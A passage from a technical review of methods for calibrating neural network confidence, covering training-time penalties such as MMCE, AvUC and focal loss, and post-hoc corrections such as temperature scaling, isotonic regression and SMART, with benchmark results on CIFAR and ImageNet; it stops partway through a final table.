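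Karandikar and colleagues keep the bins but blur their edges, so that each output belongs partly to several bins. An output with confidence $c$ belongs to the bin centred at $\xi_j$ in the proportion

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_m e^{-(c-\xi_m)^2/T}}$$

With 15 bins and $T = 0.0001$, a confidence of 0.93 belongs 99% to the bin centred at 0.9. With $T = 0.01$, it belongs about 41% to that bin and 39% to the next one up. Using these proportions to compute each bin's size, accuracy and average confidence turns ECE into a smooth penalty, called soft-binned ECE. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) extends the kernel approach to other kinds of calibration, including for models that predict quantities rather than classes.

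### When the training set runs out of errors

A penalty computed on training data compares confidence with *training* accuracy. If a network makes one mistake in a batch of 128 images and is equally confident about every image, the original, unweighted MMCE is lowest at a confidence of 127/128, or 0.992. That is far too high if the network gets only 77% of new images right. If it makes no mistakes in the batch, the penalty is lowest at a confidence of 1, as is cross-entropy. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE can't prevent overfitting at that point.

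Reweighting helps only while the model still makes errors. A single misclassified image at 0.99 confidence can lower the confidence of correctly classified images near 1 in the same batch, but a batch with no errors contains nothing that would lower it. Soft-binned ECE has the same weakness.

Published results for MMCE vary a lot. In ResNet-50 tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, it lowered ECE only from 0.175 to 0.153 on CIFAR-100 and slightly raised ECE on CIFAR-10. Karandikar and colleagues found much larger reductions with a wide network, from 0.091 to 0.048 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.056 to 0.016 on CIFAR-10. They tuned both the penalty strength and weight decay, which may account for some of the difference. They also propose a modified procedure, interleaved training, for networks that memorize the training set, and report that it still lowers ECE on test images.

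### Tuning the loss on held-out data

Bohdal and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring calibration on images that the network doesn't train on. Their method, meta-calibration, learns how much label smoothing to use, either one strength for all classes or one for each class. It repeats three steps:

1. Update the network on a training batch, using cross-entropy with the current smoothing.
2. Measure a smooth version of ECE on a held-out batch.
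3. Work out how a different smoothing strength in the update would have changed that ECE, and adjust the strength accordingly.

To save time, the third step computes the effect of smoothing through only one update of the last layer. The network can memorize little about the held-out images because they influence it only through the smoothing strengths.

The comparison with a direct penalty is striking. These are the results for ResNet-18, with one smoothing strength per class:

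| | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.0% | 0.042 | 22.9% | 0.088 |
| Smooth ECE added to the training loss | 10.2% | 0.038 | 29.5% | 0.044 |
| Smoothing tuned on held-out ECE | 5.2% | 0.014 | 24.0% | 0.034 |
| Smoothing tuned on held-out cross-entropy | 5.2% | 0.015 | 24.3% | 0.047 |

Adding the smooth ECE directly to the loss doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 and barely improved calibration. Tuning the smoothing worked far better, but most of that improvement didn't require a calibration measure. The last row shows that tuning it with plain cross-entropy on held-out images worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 and gave most of the gain on CIFAR-100.

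Meta-calibration makes training much slower. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 2.8 hours with cross-entropy, 6.7 hours with one learned smoothing strength and 10.1 hours with one per class. For ResNet-50, the times were 8.9, 21.4 and 24.3 hours. In the time the per-class version takes on ResNet-18, a developer could train three ordinary networks with different fixed strengths and keep the best, though testing a separate strength for every class by hand would be impractical.

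The method also sets aside an extra 10% of the training images. Bohdal and colleagues tried retraining with these images included, keeping the smoothing strengths fixed at their final values. On CIFAR-10, this improved both accuracy and ECE. On CIFAR-100, ECE worsened from 0.034 to 0.064, so the changes in smoothing during training seem to have mattered there.

Wang and Golebiowski apply the same idea to focal loss. A small second network takes the main network's internal representation of each example as input and outputs a focal exponent for it. They train the second network to lower a smooth calibration error on validation data. The exponent can then vary continuously instead of following the hand-made schedule of 3 and 5, but the method requires training another network.

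### Sorting outputs into four cells

Calibration penalties compare averages, so they don't directly ask for lower confidence on wrong outputs than on right ones. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, propose a loss that does. It sorts the outputs in each batch into four cells:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | $n_{AC}$ (wanted) | $n_{AU}$ (unwanted) |
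| Wrong | $n_{IC}$ (unwanted) | $n_{IU}$ (wanted) |

An output counts as uncertain if the entropy of the model's probabilities is above a threshold. After a few epochs of ordinary training, Krishnan and Tickoo set the threshold halfway between the average entropy of right outputs and that of wrong ones. The accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration loss (AvUC) is then

$$L_{\text{AvUC}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right)$$

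The loss is zero when every correct output is certain and every incorrect one is uncertain. It counts confident errors separately, in the $n_{IC}$ cell, so it comes closer than focal loss to penalizing them explicitly.

Despite its name, AvUC rewards separation more than calibration. If the model can't tell apart a group of outputs, 80% of which are right, marking them all as certain puts 80% in the wanted cells, while marking them all as uncertain puts only 20% there. The loss therefore favours certainty for any such group that is right more than half the time, the same flaw that makes the absolute difference $|c - o|$ a bad score. AvUC works as an addition to cross-entropy, which pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities.

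Simple counts have no useful gradient, so Krishnan and Tickoo replace them with weighted sums. Each confident error with confidence $c$ and entropy $u$ adds

$$(1 - c)(1 - \tanh u)$$

to $n_{IC}$. Karandikar and colleagues noticed that this can backfire. With two classes, a wrong output at 0.8 adds 0.108 to the cell, and one at 0.99 adds only 0.009, assuming that both count as certain. The loss therefore falls as the mistake becomes *more* confident. Krishnan and Tickoo had built and tested the method mainly on Bayesian networks, which average predictions over many random draws of the weights. In ordinary networks, Karandikar and colleagues found that it gave poor calibration, and that blocking the gradient through $c$ fixed the problem.

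Their own version, soft AvUC, drops the factor that depends on $c$ and replaces the hard entropy threshold with a gradual one. Making a wrong output less certain now always lowers the loss. The table shows their results on CIFAR, where they combined the new penalties with focal loss. They calculate ECE with squared gaps and equal numbers of outputs in each bin, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Mukhoti and colleagues.

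| | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + MMCE | Focal | Focal + soft-binned ECE | Focal + soft AvUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.056 | 0.016 | 0.055 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

On ImageNet, adding soft AvUC to cross-entropy lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.038 to 0.023 and accuracy from 75.8% to 75.6%. The soft-binned ECE loss reduced calibration error less, to 0.031, and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

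Bohdal and colleagues, who had a competing method, found much less benefit. On CIFAR-100, adding soft AvUC to focal loss lowered ECE from 0.028 to 0.025 for ResNet-18 but raised it from 0.048 to 0.053 for ResNet-50. Soft AvUC also depends on the network making mistakes in training. If it makes none, two of the four cells are empty, and the network can lower the loss only by becoming more certain of every prediction.

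### Remembering earlier mistakes

A network that now gets every training image right may have got some of them wrong for dozens of epochs. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, use that history to decide which images deserve more confidence. Let $a_i$ be the share of past epochs in which the network classified image $i$ correctly, and $c_i$ its current confidence. For two images with $a_i > a_j$, their correctness ranking loss is

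$$L_{\text{CR}} = \max\bigl(0,\; (a_i - a_j) - (c_i - c_j)\bigr)$$

If the network has been right about one image in 95% of epochs and about another in 60%, the loss penalizes it when its confidences in the two differ by less than 0.35. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.98, for example, give a penalty of 0.34. Pairs that the network has been right about equally often give no penalty. Training adds a multiple of this loss to cross-entropy and compares each image only with the next one in the batch, so the extra computation is negligible.

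Using each image's history gives this loss an advantage over MMCE and AvUC, because images in a batch can have different records even when the network classifies them all correctly. The signal fades, though, since every further correct epoch moves $a_i$ closer to 1. $a_i$ is also only a stand-in for the chance of being right on a new image. Moon and colleagues note that the network's successive answers to the same image aren't independent, so the frequency of correct answers is not a proper estimate of a probability.

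For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, the ranking loss lowered expected calibration error from 0.045 to 0.012 with almost no change in accuracy. It also lowered the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 0.91% to 0.60%. For a VGG-16 network, that rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.68%.

The ranking loss greatly improved calibration and sometimes the overall ranking of answers by confidence, but it had little effect on wrong answers given as much confidence as right ones. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, the ordinary 110-layer network also accepted 40% of its wrong answers, and the network trained with the ranking loss accepted 39%. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

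### Training the calibrator with the model

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, leave cross-entropy alone and change how fast different parts of the network learn. A post-hoc fix adds a small calibrator, such as a temperature, to a finished network. Their method, COG, instead trains the network and the calibrator together on the same batches with the same loss $L$:

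$$\theta_{\text{cal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cal}} - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_{\text{cal}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_{\text{net}}} L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

Here $\theta_{\text{cal}}$ stands for the calibrator's parameters and $\theta_{\text{net}}$ for the rest of the network's. The only difference from ordinary training is that the calibrator has a lower learning rate. Both updates use the same gradient computation, so each step takes about as much compute as usual, and the method needs no held-out calibration data.

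The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix applied to the logits or several extra layers. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend using the network's existing last layer, so the method consists only of training that layer more slowly than the others.

They justify this as a game between a leader and a follower, in which the calibrator moves slowly and the network adapts to it. Under standard assumptions, this leads to a locally stable solution, but that doesn't explain why the solution should be well calibrated. Both players minimize the same cross-entropy on the same training images, so training still pushes the network towards certainty. Any benefit must come from the path that training takes, as with early stopping. A slow last layer may help by delaying the weight growth that Mukhoti and colleagues linked to overconfidence, although the earlier layers could compensate with larger outputs.

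Some of the results are good. For a 101-layer network on CIFAR-100, slowing the last layer lowered cross-entropy on test images from 2.98 to 1.08 and raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5%. But the 65.0% baseline was weak, since Mukhoti and colleagues had reached about 77% on the same dataset with a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, test cross-entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.38, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 90.5% to 89.9%.

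The choice of calibrator mattered more for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Training the last layer more slowly lowered cross-entropy from 0.81 to 0.76, but adding a slowly trained temperature or matrix left it at 0.81. The method may be most convenient when one network performs many tasks. On celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, a single extra learning rate replaced 40 separate calibrators, and average cross-entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.21.

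## What can a correction applied after training fix, and what can it not?

A post-hoc fix can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, often in seconds and without retraining the network. It can't find mistakes that the network's outputs don't already reveal.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling replaces each logit $z_k$ with $z_k/T$, using the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities change like this:

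| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The first class stays on top at every temperature, so the correction never changes an answer.

Fitting is easy because cross-entropy has a single minimum as $1/T$ varies. At that point, the average logit of the right class equals the average logit weighted by the model's probabilities. The classifier from earlier gives every image logits of 4, 2 and 1 and is right 90% of the time. Its average logit for the right class is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, and a temperature of 0.78 makes the two averages match. The overconfident version with doubled logits needs a temperature of 1.56. Both versions then have a confidence of 0.91, so the correction has fully undone the doubling.

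### More flexible corrections

A correction that uses a single number can't help much if a model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Other corrections are more flexible, but they can also go wrong in more ways.

**Platt scaling** is for problems with two classes. It multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, $\sigma(az + b)$, so it can also correct a model that favours one class. Some software, including scikit-learn, applies the formula to the probability instead of the logit. That version distorts even a perfectly calibrated model, because no linear function of $p$ equals the logit of $p$. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that the logit version lowered the Brier score on image tasks by 0.034 and the probability version by 0.011.

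**Isotonic regression** assumes only that corrected confidence should never fall as raw confidence rises. Suppose five held-out outputs have confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The outputs at 0.6 and 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the method assigns their average accuracy to both. The corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

This small example shows both of the method's risks. Outputs that had different confidences now share one, and the top two have a confidence of 1 based on only two examples. If a later output with a confidence of 1 is wrong, the log loss becomes infinite. In 832 *CalArena* experiments on tabular data, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.002 on average but raised log loss by 0.16, with a margin of error about as large as the increase.

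A variant called Venn–Abers avoids certainty by fitting the isotonic curve twice for each new input, once as if the input belonged to the positive class, which gives it a value $p_1$, and once as if it didn't, which gives $p_0$. The corrected probability is $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$. Suppose the new input has the highest score so far and the ten held-out examples just below it were all positive. Ordinary isotonic regression gives it a probability of 1. Venn–Abers gives $p_1 = 1$ and $p_0 = 10/11$, which combine to 0.92.

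**Histogram binning** replaces each probability with the rate observed in its bin. That rate is noisy when the bin holds few examples. In the same 832 experiments, the version with the same number of examples in each bin ranked first of 20 options on ECE but last on the Brier score, below leaving the model uncorrected.

**Matrix scaling** handles many classes by computing new logits $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the model's original logits, $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a list of offsets. It can correct for specific confusions, such as a model mistaking wolves for dogs more often than the reverse. But it has $K^2 + K$ parameters for $K$ classes, which is 110 for ten classes and about a million for ImageNet's thousand, so it easily overfits a small held-out set. It can also change the model's answers. Vector scaling keeps only one multiplier and one offset per class.

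### Which corrections work best?

*CalArena*, from May 2026, is the largest comparison of these methods. Instead of ECE, it scores each correction $g$ by how much it lowers a proper loss $\ell$ on test data:

$$\text{improvement} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)\bigr]$$

A correction applied after training can't lower refinement error, so it can improve the score only by improving calibration. A correction that throws away useful information makes the score worse.

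With two classes, the best methods overall were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration (which can adjust the two ends of the confidence range separately) and quadratic scaling (which adds a squared logit to Platt's formula). With more classes, structured matrix scaling, a form of matrix scaling that penalizes large adjustments more heavily when data are scarce, clearly did best. Plain matrix scaling did little better than a single temperature. Off-the-shelf classifiers such as XGBoost, used as corrections, did worse than methods designed for that purpose.

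The size of the benefit varied much more than the ranking suggests. These are the largest average reductions in the Brier score in four of the seven groups of experiments:

| | Experiments | Best correction | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tabular models, two classes | 832 | Quadratic scaling | 0.004 ± 0.004 |
| Newer tabular models, two classes | 314 | Quadratic scaling | 0.003 ± 0.005 |
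| Image models, two classes | 13 | Venn–Abers | 0.035 ± 0.017 |
| Older tabular models, more classes | 520 | Structured matrix scaling | 0.006 ± 0.004 |

On two-class tabular data, the average gain is hard to tell from zero. On images it is about ten times as large, which makes sense given how overconfident image networks can be. But only 41 of the benchmark's 1,791 experiments used images, and none used language models.

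ImageNet was an exception to the general ranking. Structured matrix scaling was too slow to run with a thousand classes, and every method that corrected one class at a time made the predictions worse. Ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution, worked best.

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) also found that corrections can hurt strong models. They tested five corrections on 21 kinds of classifier, using two-class tabular data. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of cases, Venn–Abers in 63%, and Platt scaling in only 50%. CatBoost and TabICL, two of the best models, usually had a lower log loss without any correction.

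Part of the loss may come from holding out data rather than from the corrections. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration examples out of the training set, so the corrected models learned from less data. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, but a developer with limited data faces the same trade-off between training and calibration examples.

### Inputs with the same probabilities

If a network assigns the same probabilities to two photographs but classifies only one correctly, a correction that uses only those probabilities must return the same result for both. It can lower the confidence of the wrong answer only by also lowering that of the right one.

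If a network gives 1,000 answers with 0.99 confidence and 800 are right, a good correction lowers the confidence of all 1,000 to 0.80. No wrong answers remain above 0.9, which helps anyone who takes the number at face value. But the right answers also fall below 0.9, and the user still can't tell which 200 are wrong.

A correction that only adjusts a model's confidence scores can't separate inputs that received the same score, so it never lowers refinement error. But it can raise refinement error by giving the same confidence to groups of answers with different accuracies. Suppose a model gives different confidences to two equally large groups of answers, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Under the Brier score, their refinement error is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.17. Giving both groups a confidence of 0.7 raises it to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

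This limit applies to the whole list of class probabilities. With three or more classes, a correction can still change how answers rank by their highest probability. For example, logits of 4, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.96, and logits of 9, 6 and 0 give 0.95. At a temperature of 2, the confidences are 0.79 and 0.81, so the second answer ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC slightly.

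The limit also depends on what the correction receives as input. Logit normalization avoided this limit in label-smoothed networks by using the logits themselves. A correction that takes the image or the network's internal features as input has even more information to use.

### When classes overlap

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that temperature scaling can fail badly even with the ideal temperature. The result applies to networks that fit every training label, on data where some inputs could belong to more than one class.

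Suppose two of 1,000 classes are equally likely for an input and the rest are impossible. A network that has memorized a nearby training example from one of the two gives that class a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. The second plausible class now has the same logit as the 998 impossible ones, so no temperature can raise its probability above 0.001. The best temperature, about 1.45, gives a probability of 0.5 to the first class and 0.0005 to each of the others. The expected cross-entropy is then 4.1, compared with 0.69 for the true probabilities and 6.9 for a uniform guess.

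In the theorem, the gap between the true and corrected probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at least proportional to

$$\Bigl(1 - s - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr) \log k$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $s$ runs from 0, when paired classes overlap completely, to 1, when they don't overlap. Chidambaram and Ge describe this as no better than random for large $k$, but that holds only up to a constant factor, as the 4.1 and 6.9 in the example show. The example's top confidence is also perfectly calibrated, since the network says 0.5 and is right half the time. The failure lies in how the other half of the probability is spread. And the proof assumes that the network gives all the wrong classes similar logits, whereas a real network might well give the second plausible class a higher one.

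A change to training can avoid the problem. *Mixup* trains a network on blends of two examples, $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, with the target probability split between their labels in the same proportions. The network then has to give intermediate probabilities between training examples instead of applying each memorized label to the inputs around it. Chidambaram and Ge prove that a version of Mixup keeps the error below a constant, however much the classes overlap. For inputs with $d$ features, this version blends $d+1$ examples at a time, which is impractical for images. The proof also requires unrelated classes to be far apart.

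Their experiments are less convincing than the theory. In one, they trained a 50-layer network to separate two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 300 dimensions. The first column gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which follows from the distance between the clouds:

| Best possible accuracy | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Cross-entropy, Mixup | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Mixup |
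|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| 67% | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.405 | 0.148 |
| 53% | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.469 | 0.195 |

When the overlap is large, the cross-entropies of 3.73 and 4.30 after temperature scaling suggest that the search for the temperature stopped much too early. With two classes, a very high temperature gives every input probabilities close to 0.5 and a cross-entropy of about 0.69, so a properly fitted temperature should do at least about that well. Mixup seems to do much better than temperature scaling in both rows, but a cross-entropy of 0.69 would have beaten it.

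The same problem shows up on CIFAR-100, where temperature scaling has a reported cross-entropy of 5.50 even without added label noise. That is worse than a uniform guess over the 100 classes, which scores 4.61. The proof still identifies a weakness in correcting all inputs with one number, but these experiments can't show how much it matters in practice.

### A different temperature for each input

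Several newer methods vary the temperature from input to input. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) presents SMART, which uses a network with 49 parameters to compute the temperature from the *margin*, the gap $m$ between the two largest logits.

They justify this choice by showing that the margin narrows down the temperature needed to reach a given confidence $\hat p$. If $\hat p$ is above 0.5 and $S = 1/\hat p - 1$, then

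$$\frac{m}{-\log\bigl(S/(K-1)\bigr)} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \frac{m}{-\log S}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 have a margin of 3, so reaching a confidence of 0.8 takes a temperature between 1.44 and 2.16 (the exact value is 1.65). The largest logit alone gives no such bounds. The formula gives the temperature range for a target confidence, but the small network has to learn what the target should be from held-out data.

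SMART learns by minimizing a smoothed version of ECE instead of cross-entropy, and this choice matters a lot. The table gives ECE on ImageNet:

| | No correction | Temperature scaling | SMART | SMART fitted with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.036 |

For the Vision Transformer, SMART loses its whole advantage over temperature scaling when it uses cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues see this as a flaw in cross-entropy. When they fitted SMART with cross-entropy on another Vision Transformer, the loss kept falling for 80 epochs, but ECE started to rise after epoch 30.

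This differs from *CalArena*, where a lower loss after correction always means better calibration, because the two papers measure different things. ECE covers only the top class, while cross-entropy depends on all the probabilities and can improve even when the top one gets slightly worse. Someone who only needs a reliable confidence in the model's answer may prefer SMART's approach. But a method that trains on a form of ECE has a built-in advantage when tested on ECE, and Guo and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the best on proper scores.

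The refinement limit also applies to SMART. The margin it uses to set the temperature equals $\log(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest probabilities, so two inputs with the same probabilities always get the same temperature.

The same is true of the method that Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) propose in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. It sets the temperature by rank:

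$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of held-out examples whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted with cross-entropy. If both are 1, the least confident outputs get a temperature near 2 and the most confident get 1. This method suits models that are worst calibrated at low confidence, a pattern Chakraborty and colleagues observed on standard image data. It is poorly suited to correcting confident errors because the most confident outputs always get the smallest correction.

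### Looking beyond the outputs

Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, do use information from outside the final probabilities, and they aim directly at confident errors. Their method treats each input as follows:

1. Run the network several times with dropout switched on and average the probabilities.
2. Find the 20 held-out examples whose internal features are most similar to the input's.
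3. Check how much probability the network gave to the right class for each of those neighbours, and use this to list the plausible classes for the new input.
4. If the list contains only the network's own answer, treat the answer as probably right and apply isotonic regression. Otherwise, treat it as suspect and pull its probabilities towards uniform.

For suspect answers, the method fits isotonic regression to the targets $\beta p + (1-\beta)/C$, where $p$ is the original confidence, $C$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. These targets increase linearly with $p$, so the regression reproduces them exactly. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.9$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.90. This step doesn't use the suspect examples' true labels, so the new confidence isn't an estimate of how often such answers are right. Overall ECE is worse than with ordinary isotonic regression,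 which Gharoun and colleagues accept in exchange for fewer confident errors.

The method can in principle lower refinement error, because two inputs with identical probabilities can have different neighbours. On CIFAR-10, with features from the BiT network, it flagged 14.5% of answers as suspect. About 33% of these were wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. In all six combinations of dataset and network, however, most of the flagged answers were right.

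The more important test is whether the neighbours reveal anything that the probabilities don't. Gharoun and colleagues call a prediction certain if its entropy is below a threshold, and at most thresholds their method leaves far fewer wrong answers marked as certain. It also leaves fewer right ones, and a stricter threshold would have that effect on its own. These results are for CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into 20, again with BiT, as shares of all predictions:

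| | Right and certain | Wrong and certain |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression, threshold 0.4 | 63.0% | 6.7% |
| New method, threshold 0.4 | 50.5% | 2.4% |
| Isotonic regression, threshold 0.3 | 52.3% | 3.2% |

At the same threshold, the new method removes almost two thirds of the confident errors. Isotonic regression with a threshold of 0.3 achieves most of that reduction and keeps slightly more of the right answers.

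This was the method's best case. Gharoun and colleagues also report a balanced score out of 100, the geometric mean of the share of right answers marked certain and the share of wrong answers marked uncertain. When each method uses its best of the five tested thresholds, the new method scores 1.2 points higher in this case. In the other five combinations, its score ranges from 0.4 points lower to 0.4 points higher.

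The neighbours therefore added very little information beyond the probabilities, and using them required running the network repeatedly and holding out another 15% of the data. A better error detector might add more. Some researchers train a separate classifier to predict whether a language model's answer is right.

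## If a post-hoc fix is allowed, does a special training loss still help?

Most of the losses described so far look good next to plain cross-entropy because cross-entropy leaves networks very overconfident. That comparison is a bit unfair, since temperature scaling removes most of the overconfidence in seconds. A developer who can use temperature scaling needs to know how the networks compare afterward. After scaling, label smoothing usually does worse than plain cross-entropy, and focal loss does better in some studies and worse in others. Better calibration is also a poor predictor of how easy a network's errors are to catch.

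### Cross-entropy catches up after rescaling

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the logits' absolute values to the loss. They trained a 32-layer network on three image datasets and a smaller text network on newsgroup posts, five times each. The table gives the average ECE before and after temperature scaling:

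| | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Cross-entropy had the worst ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling. Afterwards it was best on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and level with label smoothing on CIFAR-100. The only method to beat it was the L1 penalty, on the newsgroup posts. The best temperatures for cross-entropy ranged from 1.8 to 4.2, while those for label smoothing and focal loss were mostly close to 1, so rescaling changed their outputs little. When histogram binning was used instead, cross-entropy had the lowest ECE on all four datasets,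 though sometimes by a very small margin.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its ECE on the test data. This made the penalties look better in the comparison before scaling, but may have made them look worse in the comparison after scaling, because the strength that gives the lowest ECE before scaling is not necessarily the one that gives the lowest ECE after it. On the newsgroup posts, the main comparison used focal loss with an exponent of 5. In a separate test on the same posts, an exponent of 1 gave the lowest ECE after temperature scaling of all the settings tried, including plain cross-entropy, so a mild special loss did help there.

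### Do the penalties erase information?

Wang and colleagues think that the penalties destroy information about which inputs are hard. To check this, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified each training image correctly. Networks tend to learn easy images first, so a late epoch suggests a hard image. With cross-entropy, each image's largest logit varied widely, and images learned at different times had different values. With label smoothing or the L1 penalty, the values fell in a narrow range and were similar for easy and hard images.

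They also tracked the lowest ECE achievable with any temperature at each epoch. With label smoothing, this minimum began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after about epoch 100 on CIFAR-100. Stronger smoothing made it rise earlier and further. They guess that the network starts fitting the hard images at that point, while smoothing limits its confidence in the easy ones.

The account is plausible, but ECE is a strange way to test it, since a model with the same confidence in every answer can have an ECE of zero. The histogram binning results also suggest another cause. On CIFAR-10, binning reduced the smoothed network's ECE to 0.009, compared with 0.025 after temperature scaling, so most of the remaining miscalibration could be corrected, though not by a single temperature. The reliability diagrams are consistent with this, since the smoothed network was still overconfident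 on its less certain answers after scaling. The damage that smoothing does to the ranking of errors is better evidence of lost information.

If penalizing confidence harms the network, rewarding it might help. Wang and colleagues tried this with an *inverse focal loss*:

$$L = -(1+p_y)^{\bar\gamma} \log p_y$$

Ordinary focal loss shrinks the push from examples that the network already gets right with high confidence. The inverse version enlarges it. With both exponents set to 1, the push relative to cross-entropy is:

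| Probability of the right class | Focal loss | Inverse focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

As expected, the inverse loss usually made uncorrected networks more overconfident. But after temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and after histogram binning the inverse loss beat cross-entropy only on CIFAR-100. These results don't justify adopting the inverse loss, but they show that a network can become more overconfident and easier to correct at the same time.

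According to Kalampalikis and colleagues, Wang and Zhang argued in a 2024 follow-up that the problem arises because networks compress their internal representations too much, especially in the later layers, and they proposed gradually freezing the earlier layers during training.

### Focal loss can keep its lead

Mukhoti and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about focal loss a year earlier. They applied temperature scaling to every network, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data. These are some of the ECE figures afterwards:

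| | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.018 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.018 |

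The focal schedule had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, including those not shown. Label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in all 11, so the two studies largely agree on smoothing. The Brier score and MMCE, a penalty that estimates calibration error, each beat cross-entropy in fewer than half of the combinations. Focal loss had left the network badly underconfident on the film reviews, but a temperature below 1 fixed that, so focal loss beat cross-entropy there too.

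The gains on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 8,000 of 10,000 test images a confidence around 0.99 and spreads the other 2,000 evenly over the eight bins from 0.4 to 0.93. Its measured ECE would still be about 0.005 by chance, and would typically change by about 0.001 with a different set of test images. Three of the four CIFAR-10 gains are below 0.001. The gains on Tiny-ImageNet and with DenseNet on CIFAR-100 are around 0.03, far too large for this kind of chance variation to explain.

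Karandikar and colleagues got a mixed result. Their version of ECE squares the gaps, which gives higher figures. After temperature scaling, it was:

| | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + MMCE | Focal | Focal + soft-binned ECE | Focal + soft AvUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
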